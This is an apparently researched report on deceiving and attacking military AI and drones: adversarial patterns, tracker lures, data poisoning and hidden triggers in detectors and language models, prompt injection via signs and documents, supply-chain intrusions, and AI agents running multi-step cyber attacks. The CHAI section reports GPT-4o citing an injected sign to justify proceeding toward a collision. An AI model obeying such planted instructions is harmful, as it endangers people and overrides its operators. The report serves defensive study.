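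Covering the roof with any pattern probably accounts for some of the effect. Woo and Lee measured detection on the pasted images with mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses cars or reports false ones. The score was 56% without a pattern, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the designed one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the designed patterns, but on the roof, the random pattern accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. An army that wants to confuse this detector could get much of the benefit from a sheet printed with an arbitrary pattern.

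### FlyTrap and drones that follow people

Tracking software offers another target. Many camera drones follow a person by drawing a box around them and keeping the box the same size on the screen. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer:

new distance = starting distance × (width of what the software follows ÷ width of the person)

If a drone starts 12 metres away and its software locks onto something half as wide as the person, the drone will move in to 6 metres.

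Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used this behaviour in *FlyTrap* to lure drones with a printed umbrella. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the tracking software locks onto a small part of its pattern. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up finer details, which on some of the umbrellas were designed to shrink the tracking box further and keep drawing the drone in.

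FlyTrap's headline 100% success rate comes from white-box tests in which an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size. One definition of success was getting within 9 metres of the umbrella, the range of a net gun, but runs started 6 to 12 metres away, so some began inside that limit. Under the stricter definition, getting within half a metre, two umbrellas designed to keep shrinking the box succeeded every time, while those without that design never did.

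The flights with commercial drones are better evidence. Xie and colleagues flew each of three models ten times without knowing how its software worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

Only one of the umbrellas fooled these drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, which may explain why it worked on unfamiliar software. It was not one of the two that had reached half a metre in the white-box tests. With only ten flights, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

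The tests used consumer drones at close range, whereas a military surveillance drone may watch from several kilometres away, where an umbrella would look tiny. The result is more relevant to attack drones with terminal guidance, since their software also follows a marked object from frame to frame. Drawing such a drone closer would be pointless, but a pattern that moved the tracking box off a vehicle might make the drone miss, though Xie and colleagues did not test this.

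### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

*Data poisoning* corrupts the examples a model learns from. In its crude form, an attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures until accuracy falls, which the developers are likely to notice. A *hidden trigger*, or backdoor, is harder to find because the model makes mistakes only when a mark or phrase the attacker chose appears.

Suppose an army trains a detector on 10,000 pictures, and an attacker slips in 100 pictures of military lorries with a particular roof marking, all labelled "bus". The detector may learn that the marking means "bus". If none of the army's test pictures contains the marking, the detector can score as well as one trained on clean data. The attacker then paints the marking on its own lorries so that the detector classes them as buses. If the attacker instead added pictures of marked buses labelled "military lorry", the detector could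 mistake a civilian bus with that marking for a military target.

Researchers at New York University demonstrated such a trigger in 2017. Their traffic-sign model worked normally on ordinary signs, but when a stop sign had a small sticker on it, the model usually classified it as a speed-limit sign.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning the training text with 250 false documents was enough to plant a trigger in large language models of very different sizes. For the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment did not test whether a model could be taught to give a plausible but wrong assessment of one particular unit, which is harder.

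Armies retrain their models on video from the front, where the enemy controls much of what the camera records, a problem civilian developers mostly do not face. An enemy could display decoys for weeks so that analysts label them as real vehicles. This would corrupt the training data without the enemy having to break into the database.

### Prompt injection by sign

*Prompt injection* works on models that process language. Such a model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is analysing as one input, and it cannot always distinguish between them. An attacker can therefore insert instructions into the material. For example, a robot that uses a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, can follow instructions written on a poster.

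In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on three simulated or image-based tasks and a small robot car. In one task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In another, a drone searched for a Santa Cruz police car, and the attackers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. In the third, a driving system had to choose a safe action based on street photographs. The team adjusted the signs' wording and colours using one set of images, then tested the signs on new images.

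For the robot car, the researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the car's camera. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attackers wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof (simulated) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
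| Finding a police car (simulated) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving (street photographs) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, often made the dangerous choice anyway. In the driving task, the sign raised its rate of dangerous choices by only 18 points. GPT-4o made fewer dangerous choices without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

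A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but appearance also had an effect. In the landing task, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours fooled GPT-4o about 26% of the time, and adjusting the colours raised this to 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving examples shown, so people nearby may not understand a sign that misdirects a machine.

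In a more realistic simulation, where the drone took new pictures as it flew, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs. No real drone flew in any of these tests, and the attackers knew the task and the model's standing instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer models. Most of the target-tracking systems described so far have no language model and would not respond to a written order.

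### Prompt injection by text

Decision-support software is more exposed to written instructions than most drones because it is built to read documents. An intelligence officer might ask a language model to summarise 500 intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts, many of them written by the enemy. If one contains an instruction to leave out a certain bridge, the summary may do so with no sign of the omission. The officer would have to read all 500 documents to be sure that nothing was missing.

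This risk extends to ordinary office software. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw called EchoLeak, which allowed a single email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, disclose a user's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

The damage from prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can produce misleading ones, but an agent that can also search databases and send messages may carry out the attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is therefore a particular concern for projects such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence systems continuously.

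### Evidence from combat

Ordinary decoys are well documented in war, but there is little public evidence of adversarial patterns, poisoned data or prompt injection in combat. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because a successful attack may leave little trace. A detector that misses a lorry, for example, produces no alert for anyone to investigate.

The best-known possible case dates from 2023, when satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her explanation makes deception plausible, but it does not show that a weapon ever missed because of the tyres. They would also be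 closer to improvised camouflage than to a pattern designed to fool a particular model.

### Defences and their measured limits

*Several kinds of sensor* make simple deception harder. In the earlier example with 10 launchers and 30 decoys, suppose the army adds a heat sensor that accepts 90% of real launchers and 20% of decoys. If its errors are independent of the camera's, requiring both to agree leaves about eight real launchers and two decoys, instead of nine of each with the camera alone. The enemy can respond by heating the decoys. An attack can also target two sensors at once. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects that a driving system combining a camera and a laser scanner failed to detect, with success rates above 90% in their tests.

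*Training on attacks*, or adversarial training, adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data. It helps against the kinds of alteration included in training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the best such models in 2024 correctly labelled about 94% of unaltered pictures and about 74% of pictures altered within a fixed limit. That limit allows only slight changes to each pixel, whereas a printed sheet can replace part of the image. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for software that tracks a single object.

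*Input checks* look for results that do not make sense, such as a "person" whose box has the wrong shape. Xie and colleagues tested three published checks against their umbrella patterns, two on recorded video and one in a flight simulator. PercepGuard, which examines how the box changes over time, raised an alarm in 61% of ordinary attacks. When the researchers redesigned the patterns to keep the box human-shaped, PercepGuard caught fewer than 3% of attacks.

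VOGUES, which also checks body posture, did better, catching 52% of the redesigned attacks. But it also raised an alarm for 66% of plain umbrellas, so an operator would face frequent false alarms in the rain. Loosening the check enough to ignore plain umbrellas would probably let most of the adversarial ones through. The third check, VisionGuard, which looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's movement, missed the attack at every setting the team tried.

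Defences against written commands have a similar weakness. Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of images or training models to resist it, but tested neither. Removing all text would stop a robot from reading a genuine warning sign. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks on language models. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

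A more robust approach limits what a deceived model can do. The model that reads enemy documents can run without access to weapons, messages or other databases, while ordinary software carries out only the steps the operator requested. The model may still write a false summary. Operators can address this risk by comparing its output with a source the enemy did not supply, such as the maps and second platforms suggested in the Pentagon's targeting guidance.

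*Red teams* attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before an enemy does. DARPA's GARD programme, which began in 2020, developed defences against deception and public tools for testing them. Its successor in this area, SABER, started in 2025 and aims to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. The team is meant to combine physical deception, attacks on models, electronic warfare and cyber attacks against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Researchers usually test one kind of attack at a time, but an enemy could jam a drone's link and then show its camera a decoy while no operator is watching.

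The Pentagon has also tried red-teaming language models with large groups. In a pilot it described in January 2025, more than 200 participants tested models for use in military medicine and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. These findings can help direct further testing, but they do not measure how often the models fail in use.

A test in which every attack fails is also hard to interpret. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same reasoning as with the 21 pairs of toy-vehicle photographs. An enemy will not choose attacks at random, and retraining a model on new data can introduce weaknesses that did not exist when it was last tested.

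## Attacks through software, updates and command networks

An intruder who changes a machine's software can affect it wherever it is, whereas jamming, spoofing and decoys act from outside and mostly on machines near the attacker. The change may go unnoticed until the machine is in use. Armies buy identical machines in large numbers, so one change may work on hundreds of them.

### From the supplier's computer to the fleet

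A drone's software passes through several computers before the drone flies. Programmers at the supplier combine their own code with components from other companies. A build computer turns the result into an installable file, and an update server distributes it. Soldiers install the file on a ground control station, which they use to plan flights and may also use to update the drones. In a *supply-chain attack*, an intruder reaches an army through a supplier's parts, software or updates.

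| Point of entry | What an intruder could gain | How far one intrusion could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's code or build computer | Hidden functions in trusted software | Every customer who installs that version |
| Bought-in component | A leak or a way in that the drone's maker does not know about | Every machine with that part |
| Update server | The means to send out false updates | Every customer whose systems accept them |
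| Ground control station | Flight plans, video, the crew's position, control of missions | Every drone the station commands |
| Single vehicle | Its stored data and keys | One machine, or more if they share keys |
| Command network | A view of many units, and the means to send false orders or reports | Several units at once |

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and an intruder has a separate 1% chance of taking over each one. The army should expect to lose about ten and can fly the rest. If all 1,000 take their updates from one server, and the intruder has a 1% chance of taking over that server, the expected loss is still ten drones. But the army will lose either none of them or all 1,000, possibly at the start of an offensive.

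In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the network that the operator of the KA-SAT satellite used to manage its customers' modems. Because each modem accepted commands from this network, the intruders did not have to break into the modems one by one. They sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working. Ukraine's armed forces were among the satellite's users, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

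A ground control station has the same kind of authority over its drones. Signed commands protect a drone from outsiders transmitting false ones, but a compromised station holds the signing key, so the drone will accept an intruder's commands as genuine. The intruder may do more damage by only reading the mission plans. These reveal where a crew will launch and what it wants to observe, which gives the enemy time to shell the launch site or move its own equipment.

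In 2011 Wired reported that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones by satellite. The Air Force said that the virus was a common program for stealing passwords, that it had infected a separate support network, and that crews never lost the ability to fly. Technicians suspected that it had spread through the removable drives crews used to carry maps and video between computers. If the Air Force was right, a virus that was not designed for drones reached the support systems of a secret drone programme.

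### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a drone maker near Munich, supplies its Vector reconnaissance drone to Ukraine and the German armed forces. Crews plan the drone's flights with the company's QBase software. In late October 2026 the company discovered intruders in its systems.

Quantum Systems issued a public statement on 12 November, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). The company said that an internal investigation had uncovered an active cyberattack by "hostile actors", that its staff and the authorities had contained the threat, and that users of its drones faced no risk. Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026) reports the statement in similar detail. The statement, as quoted in the press, does not mention QBase or a false update.

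Those details come from unnamed sources. The Financial Times, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites one person who said the company had told customers about a malicious file sent through the QBase update server. Der Spiegel relied on security sources, according to TRT Haber's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* (2026). In Der Spiegel's account, as retold by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the intruders broke into the corporate network and placed a program disguised as a legitimate update on internal servers. Those servers sent it to the servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, where checkers noticed the unscheduled update.

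| Claim | Quantum Systems | Financial Times | Der Spiegel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile actors attacked the company | Confirmed | Reported | Reported |
| A malicious file went out as a QBase update | Not in its statement | One source | Security sources |
| The file reached customers' servers | Not in its statement | Company reportedly warned customers | Yes, including the Bundeswehr's |
| The file reached aircraft | Says users face no risk | Not reported | Not sent directly to drones |
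| The Bundeswehr grounded the drones | Does not discuss customers' operations; says the fleet is operational | Two sources, as a precaution | Yes, the whole fleet for a time |

The German defence ministry did not comment on the grounding. Mesazhi's *Sulmi kibernetik godet prodhuesin gjerman të dronëve, flota pezullohet përkohësisht*, citing Der Spiegel via the Anadolu news agency, dates the grounding to October, so it must have followed the discovery within days. The Financial Times' sources said the grounding kept the company out of a recent exercise with the German army. It is unclear whether the attack affected Quantum's operations in Ukraine, where the company has more than 200 employees and three joint ventures.

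Some coverage went further than the evidence. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* presents the false update as confirmed by the company, and its headline names drones as the target. The file was reportedly an update for planning software, and nobody has published what it would have done once installed. It could have copied flight plans without affecting a drone, but if it had been installed on a ground control station, the intruders might have been able to reach the aircraft from there.

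The update's unscheduled timing seems to have exposed it. If the intruders had altered a scheduled release instead, customers who checked only the timetable would have accepted it. Even if no drone ever ran the file, the attack succeeded in taking a fleet of reconnaissance drones out of service. Grounding them was sensible while the Bundeswehr could not tell which computers were clean, but an enemy who knows that armies respond this way can ground a fleet with a harmless file.

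The attacker is not publicly known. Germany's military counterintelligence service, its domestic intelligence agency and its information security office are investigating. In July the domestic agency had warned that defence companies, especially those that support Ukraine, faced a high risk of Russian attack. The warning makes Russia an obvious suspect, but it is not evidence about this intrusion. Rzeczpospolita mentions a 2017 attack in which a false update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries. Western governments blamed that attack on Russian military intelligence.

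### Other suppliers and components

Three months before the Quantum attack, an intruder hijacked the web address of CubePilot, an Australian maker of autopilots. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) reports that on 24 July the intruder gained control of the settings that tell browsers which computer to contact for that address. The intruder could then redirect visitors, and also obtained certificates for the company's subdomains. Browsers use certificates to judge whether a site is genuine, so customers may have typed their passwords into an impostor's page without seeing a warning.

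CubePilot regained control the same day and told customers not to install firmware (the software built into a device) downloaded on 24 or 25 July. It was still checking its published files and had not said that any were malicious. The company's products are mostly civilian, but it also supplies guidance systems to Ukraine, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’*.

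Russia has had a similar problem. In July 2025 the developers of "1001", modified firmware that adapts Chinese DJI drones for Russian troops, said that intruders had broken into the servers that distributed it. They said the firmware itself was safe, as Quantum Systems had said of its drones. Suppliers usually know more about a breach than outsiders do, but they also have an incentive to reassure their customers.

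A component can pose a security risk even if no one has broken into the system. The Royal Navy bought 20 K3 Scouts, uncrewed surveillance boats made by the British company Kraken. A routine security check found that their cameras were sending an address in China "heartbeat" messages, which confirm that a device is switched on. LBC's *Spy cameras on Navy drones used by UK's elite special forces* reports that another company had supplied the cameras and given assurances about their security. The Navy disconnected the cameras from the internet.

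The Ministry of Defence said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed or transmitted its data. Internet cameras commonly send heartbeat signals, so the word "spy" in LBC's headline goes beyond what is known. But even a heartbeat can reveal when a boat is in use, and the camera's connection could have carried more data. A defence source quoted in Hindustan Times' *China-linked cameras found in UK Navy drones, spark security alarm* called the incident "a major failure to check origins of components". The Royal Marines had been using the boats since March.

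### Robots that can infect one another

In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid machines. That spring, they described an undocumented remote-access service preinstalled on the Go1 robot dog. Anyone with the right key to the service could see the connected robots and log into them with the default password they shared. The researchers counted 1,919 machines that had used the service.

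In September they disclosed a worse flaw in several newer models, including the Go2 dog and the G1 humanoid. These robots use Bluetooth when their owners set up the Wi-Fi connection. They all used the same built-in encryption keys, and their software did not properly check the data it received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could therefore gain full control of a robot. The researchers warned that an infected robot could then use its own Bluetooth to find and infect others nearby.

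If each infected robot infected one more every ten minutes, the number infected would double six times in an hour, going from one robot to all 64 in a warehouse of that size. The researchers showed that the flaw made such a spread possible, but nobody has reported it happening. Unitree said at the end of September that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

These are commercial robots. Military ones may have better protection, but armies also experiment with cheap commercial machines. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket launcher from the back of a robot dog that looked like a Go1.

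### What American testers have found

The United States publishes more about the security of its weapons than most countries do. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed several years of Pentagon tests. Its main finding, as reported in Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018), was that testers routinely found flaws serious enough to threaten the mission in weapons under development. In one test, a team of two needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

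ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* reports that officials in charge of the weapons had believed them secure, and that some dismissed the results as "unrealistic". That objection is fair where testers began with access that a real enemy would first have to gain, but it is much weaker for the weapons that still had default passwords.

That review is now eight years old, and later evidence is mixed. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sends in red teams during exercises. Edwards (2019) reports in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* that these teams found it harder to break in during fiscal year 2018 than before. However, DOT&E estimated that defenses were not improving faster than the abilities of likely adversaries. In its report for 2022, DOT&E wrote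 that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. DOT&E also lacked the people and equipment to imitate a foreign state's best attackers.

Since then the office itself has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts before and after:

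| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber assessment programme | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber programme recovered most of its posts, but the office as a whole got back only about a quarter of the 59 it had lost. The number of weapon programmes on its oversight list fell 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes this to several factors. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", including for programmes that bypass the normal buying process to reach troops faster. Many new drones and much new software are bought this way. GAO identified a risk but did not name any weapon that had reached troops with a flaw because of the cuts.

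### The Army's command network

In *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*, Stone (2025) reported on a memo about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an Army network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a contract worth about $100 million. The memo, dated 5 September 2025, came from Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer.

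Chiulli found that any authorised user could see all the data, that the system did not record what users did, and that several applications from outside companies had serious flaws. Stone quotes him as writing, "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure." He recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

The lack of access controls and the lack of activity records are more dangerous together. In a network with access controls, an enemy who captures a platoon leader's tablet might see only that platoon's area. In the prototype Chiulli described, the same tablet would give access to everything, and without activity records the Army could not work out afterwards what the enemy had read or changed.

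Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army replied that it had already reduced the risks. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

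The replies are plausible, since finding such flaws is the purpose of reviewing an early version. The Defense Post's *US Army Raises Security Concerns Over Next-Gen Command Platform Prototype* says the memo was part of a wider review with that aim. But the assurances came from the customer and the suppliers, all of whom wanted the programme to continue. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the network's common data layer as it moved beyond the prototype, according to Breaking Defense. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes the network as "ready to scale".

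### How AI changes the cost of an intrusion

A long intrusion used to take skilled people days or weeks of mapping a network, stealing passwords, and finding a flaw in one computer and using it to reach the next. AI agents can now do part of this work, so an attacker can try more targets with fewer experts.

To measure how well AI agents can carry out cyber attacks, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack took 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with the same amount of computing, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. More computing improved the results, and the best single run reached step 22. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed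 all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. Newer models have come out since, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

The tests did not involve weapons. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Drones also run unusual software on unusual hardware, and an attacker may have to capture one to practise on. A second simulation in the paper, of an industrial control system, was closer to attacking a drone in one respect, because success meant affecting physical equipment. The best models completed an average of fewer than two of its seven steps. But an attacker who goes through a supplier may never need to attack a weapon directly. Der Spiegel reported that the Quantum intruders started in a corporate network, which is the kind of network the 32-step test simulates.

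The missing defenders matter a great deal to the odds. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and failures cost nothing, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If each failure instead has an even chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding is:

0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

A network that does not record its users' actions, like the early NGC2 prototype, gives the attacker odds close to the first set.

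Defenders can use the same technology. In the final of a DARPA competition in August 2025, AI systems searched widely used software for flaws the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. After repairing a flaw, an army must still test the new version and install it on every drone, including those in a trench with no connection, while an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Armies that adopt AI tools also give attackers new ways in, since prompt injection can make a software agent misuse its access.

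### Signed updates

A digital signature lets a machine check where an update came from. The supplier's computer reduces the file to a short number, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the file)

The drone or ground control station calculates the hash of the file it received and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. The public key can only verify signatures, so an enemy who extracts it from a wreck cannot use it to sign a false update. An intruder who controls only the update server cannot produce a valid signature either, provided the supplier keeps the secret key elsewhere. It is not publicly known whether the false QBase file carried a valid signature, which would help show how far the intruders got.

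A digital signature does not protect customers if an intruder alters the software before the supplier signs it. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders added their code while the company's computers were building an update to its network management software. SolarWinds then signed the update, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. DOT&E noted that the attackers erased signs of their presence and kept their access for months. It warned that the Pentagon's growing use of commercial products exposed it to such attacks.

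One remedy is to require several signatures on each update. If each of three keys has a 5% chance of theft and an update needs two of them, the chance that a thief can sign falls to 0.7%. This figure holds only if the thefts are independent, so storing all three keys on the same computer removes the protection. Suppliers can also build each file on two separate computers and compare the results, which would expose code added on only one of them. Installing an update on a few drones first limits the damage if every check fails, but leaves the others with the old flaws for longer.

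### Component lists and separated networks

A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a program and their versions. When researchers discover a flaw in a common component, an army with such lists can search them to find out within minutes which drones use that component. In December 2021, when a serious flaw emerged in Log4j, a free component for recording events in programs, many organisations spent weeks finding out where they used it. A list only names the components, so it cannot reveal a hidden function in one of them. A list of the K3 Scout's hardware could have shown who made the parts in its cameras, but finding the heartbeat required a test.

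Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. A supplier can keep its build computers away from office email, and an army can keep its ground control stations off the internet. Software still has to move between the separated networks, and at Creech it probably did so on removable drives. A better arrangement is to send every update through a single point where staff check it before it goes further. A similar arrangement seems to have worked in Germany, where the false update reportedly reached servers but was not sent directly to drones.

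The drawbacks of separation grow in wartime. Ukrainian units change their drones' software often to keep up with Russian jamming, and a week of checks could leave them with drones that no longer get through. NGC2 takes the opposite approach to separation because its value comes from connecting everything. Under *zero trust*, the approach DOT&E prefers, defenders assume that intruders are already inside the network and require every user and device to prove it is authorized to access each piece of data. DOT&E found in 2022 that even partial adoption could help commands keep fighting through a cyberattack, if they had well-trained defenders.

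### Formal verification and DARPA's HACMS programme

Testing can find flaws but can rarely show that none remain. A small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all. *Formal verification* instead uses a mathematical proof to show that the program meets its specification for every input.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried this from 2012 to 2017 on vehicles including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the most important software and ran it on seL4, a verified *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). seL4 keeps programs apart, so a fault in the camera software cannot spread to the flight controls.

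Red teams easily took over the original quadcopter. After the rebuilding, a team with six weeks and the full source code could not break in. On the Little Bird helicopter, the attackers started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, to simulate a compromised component. They could crash the camera software but could not reach the flight controls from there. In a later test they attacked during flight, and the helicopter flew on normally.

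This is unusually good evidence for a security method, because the attackers had more help than a real enemy would have and the aircraft actually flew. The result is narrower than the press's phrase "unhackable drone" suggests. The proof covers seL4 and some other components, but much of the remaining software was ordinary code that the microkernel isolated. The proof also assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could leak data between programs even if the software was correct.

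Verification takes so much work that it is limited to small, critical parts. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, including the development of new methods, for some 8,700 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than eight million. Verified flight software would also fail to detect a spoofed satellite signal or a decoy, because it would process the false data exactly as its designers specified. No comparable proof exists that a neural network will recognise a lorry, partly because nobody can completely specify what a lorry looks like.

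### New Pentagon software rules

The Pentagon used to rely heavily on paperwork to approve new military software. This paperwork could take months and described the system as it stood on one day. In 2025 the Pentagon began a program called "Software Fast Track", under which it asks suppliers for component lists and outside security assessments in return for quicker decisions. That September it announced a broader set of rules, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which calls for automated checks and continuous monitoring throughout a system's life.

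Continuous monitoring suits software that changes every week, and it would address the lack of activity records described in the NGC2 memo. Automated checks are good at finding known flaws and components with a bad history. They are less likely than red teams to find a new attack route through several systems that each pass inspection. DOT&E reported in its latest annual review that it had too little data to judge whether one of the Pentagon's own large cyber projects, the architecture that links US Cyber Command's tools, could keep working under attack.

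## What a machine does when it is cut off or taken over

Operators control most armed drones by radio, and an enemy who wants to stop a drone often attacks the radio link first. Once the link fails, nobody can give the drone new orders, so engineers and commanders have to decide before launch what it will do then. If an intruder takes control instead, the link may still work, but the drone follows the intruder's orders.

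### Choices after a lost link

An armed machine that has lost its operator has six main options.

| Response | Military cost | Danger to civilians | What an enemy could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Attack lost, machine saved | Low on most routes | Can follow it to the launch site |
| Land | Attack and often the machine lost | A live warhead on the ground | Can capture the machine, with its software and keys |
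| Wait | Time and battery | Low until the battery runs out | Can keep jamming, or shoot it down |
| Destroy itself | Attack and machine lost | Blast and debris below | Can destroy many machines with one jammer |
| Finish the approved attack | Little, if the target is still there | Harm to anyone who has arrived since approval | Can put a decoy in the target's place |
| Choose a new target | Least | Highest, since no human has assessed the target | Can use decoys and misleading patterns to steer the choice |

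Large drones that lose their link usually return or circle along a preset route, because they are expensive and can land. This does not always work. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back. It flew about 37 km and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, the crew of an armed Reaper had lost control of it, and an American fighter shot it down as it headed out of Afghanistan.

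Many loitering munitions are cheap and cannot land safely, so one that loses its link must often either self-destruct or finish the attack. There is a strong military argument for letting it finish. Suppose jamming breaks the link in 60 of every 100 attacks. If those 60 munitions self-destruct, an army needs two and a half times as many to reach the same number of targets as it would without jamming. Each jammer would also protect whatever is near it.

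### A civilian car beside an approved target

Suppose a crew finds a military lorry parked on a village road and approves a strike. The munition is 7.5 km away and flies at 25 metres per second, so it will take five minutes to arrive. After two minutes, jamming cuts the crew's link to it. A minute later, a civilian car stops beside the lorry.

If the crew has set the munition to finish approved attacks, it will hit the lorry at minute five and probably kill the people in the car. If they have set it to destroy itself, it will explode 4.5 km short of the lorry, over whatever lies below. If it circles until the link returns, the car may drive away, but the lorry may leave too. With a working link, the operator would have had two minutes to notice the car and call off the attack.

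The danger grows with the time since a human last saw the target. If civilians arrive at random, on average *r* times an hour, the chance that at least one arrives during *t* hours without a human watching is:

chance = 1 − e^(−r × t)

On a road where civilians stop beside the lorry twice an hour on average, the formula gives:

| Time since a human last saw the target | Chance that a civilian has arrived |
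|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1% |
| 3 minutes | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 63% |

A drone that loses its link during an approved attack is far more dangerous to civilians if it flies on alone for half an hour than if it is already in the last seconds of its dive. Over a busy market street, even three minutes of flying alone could be too dangerous.

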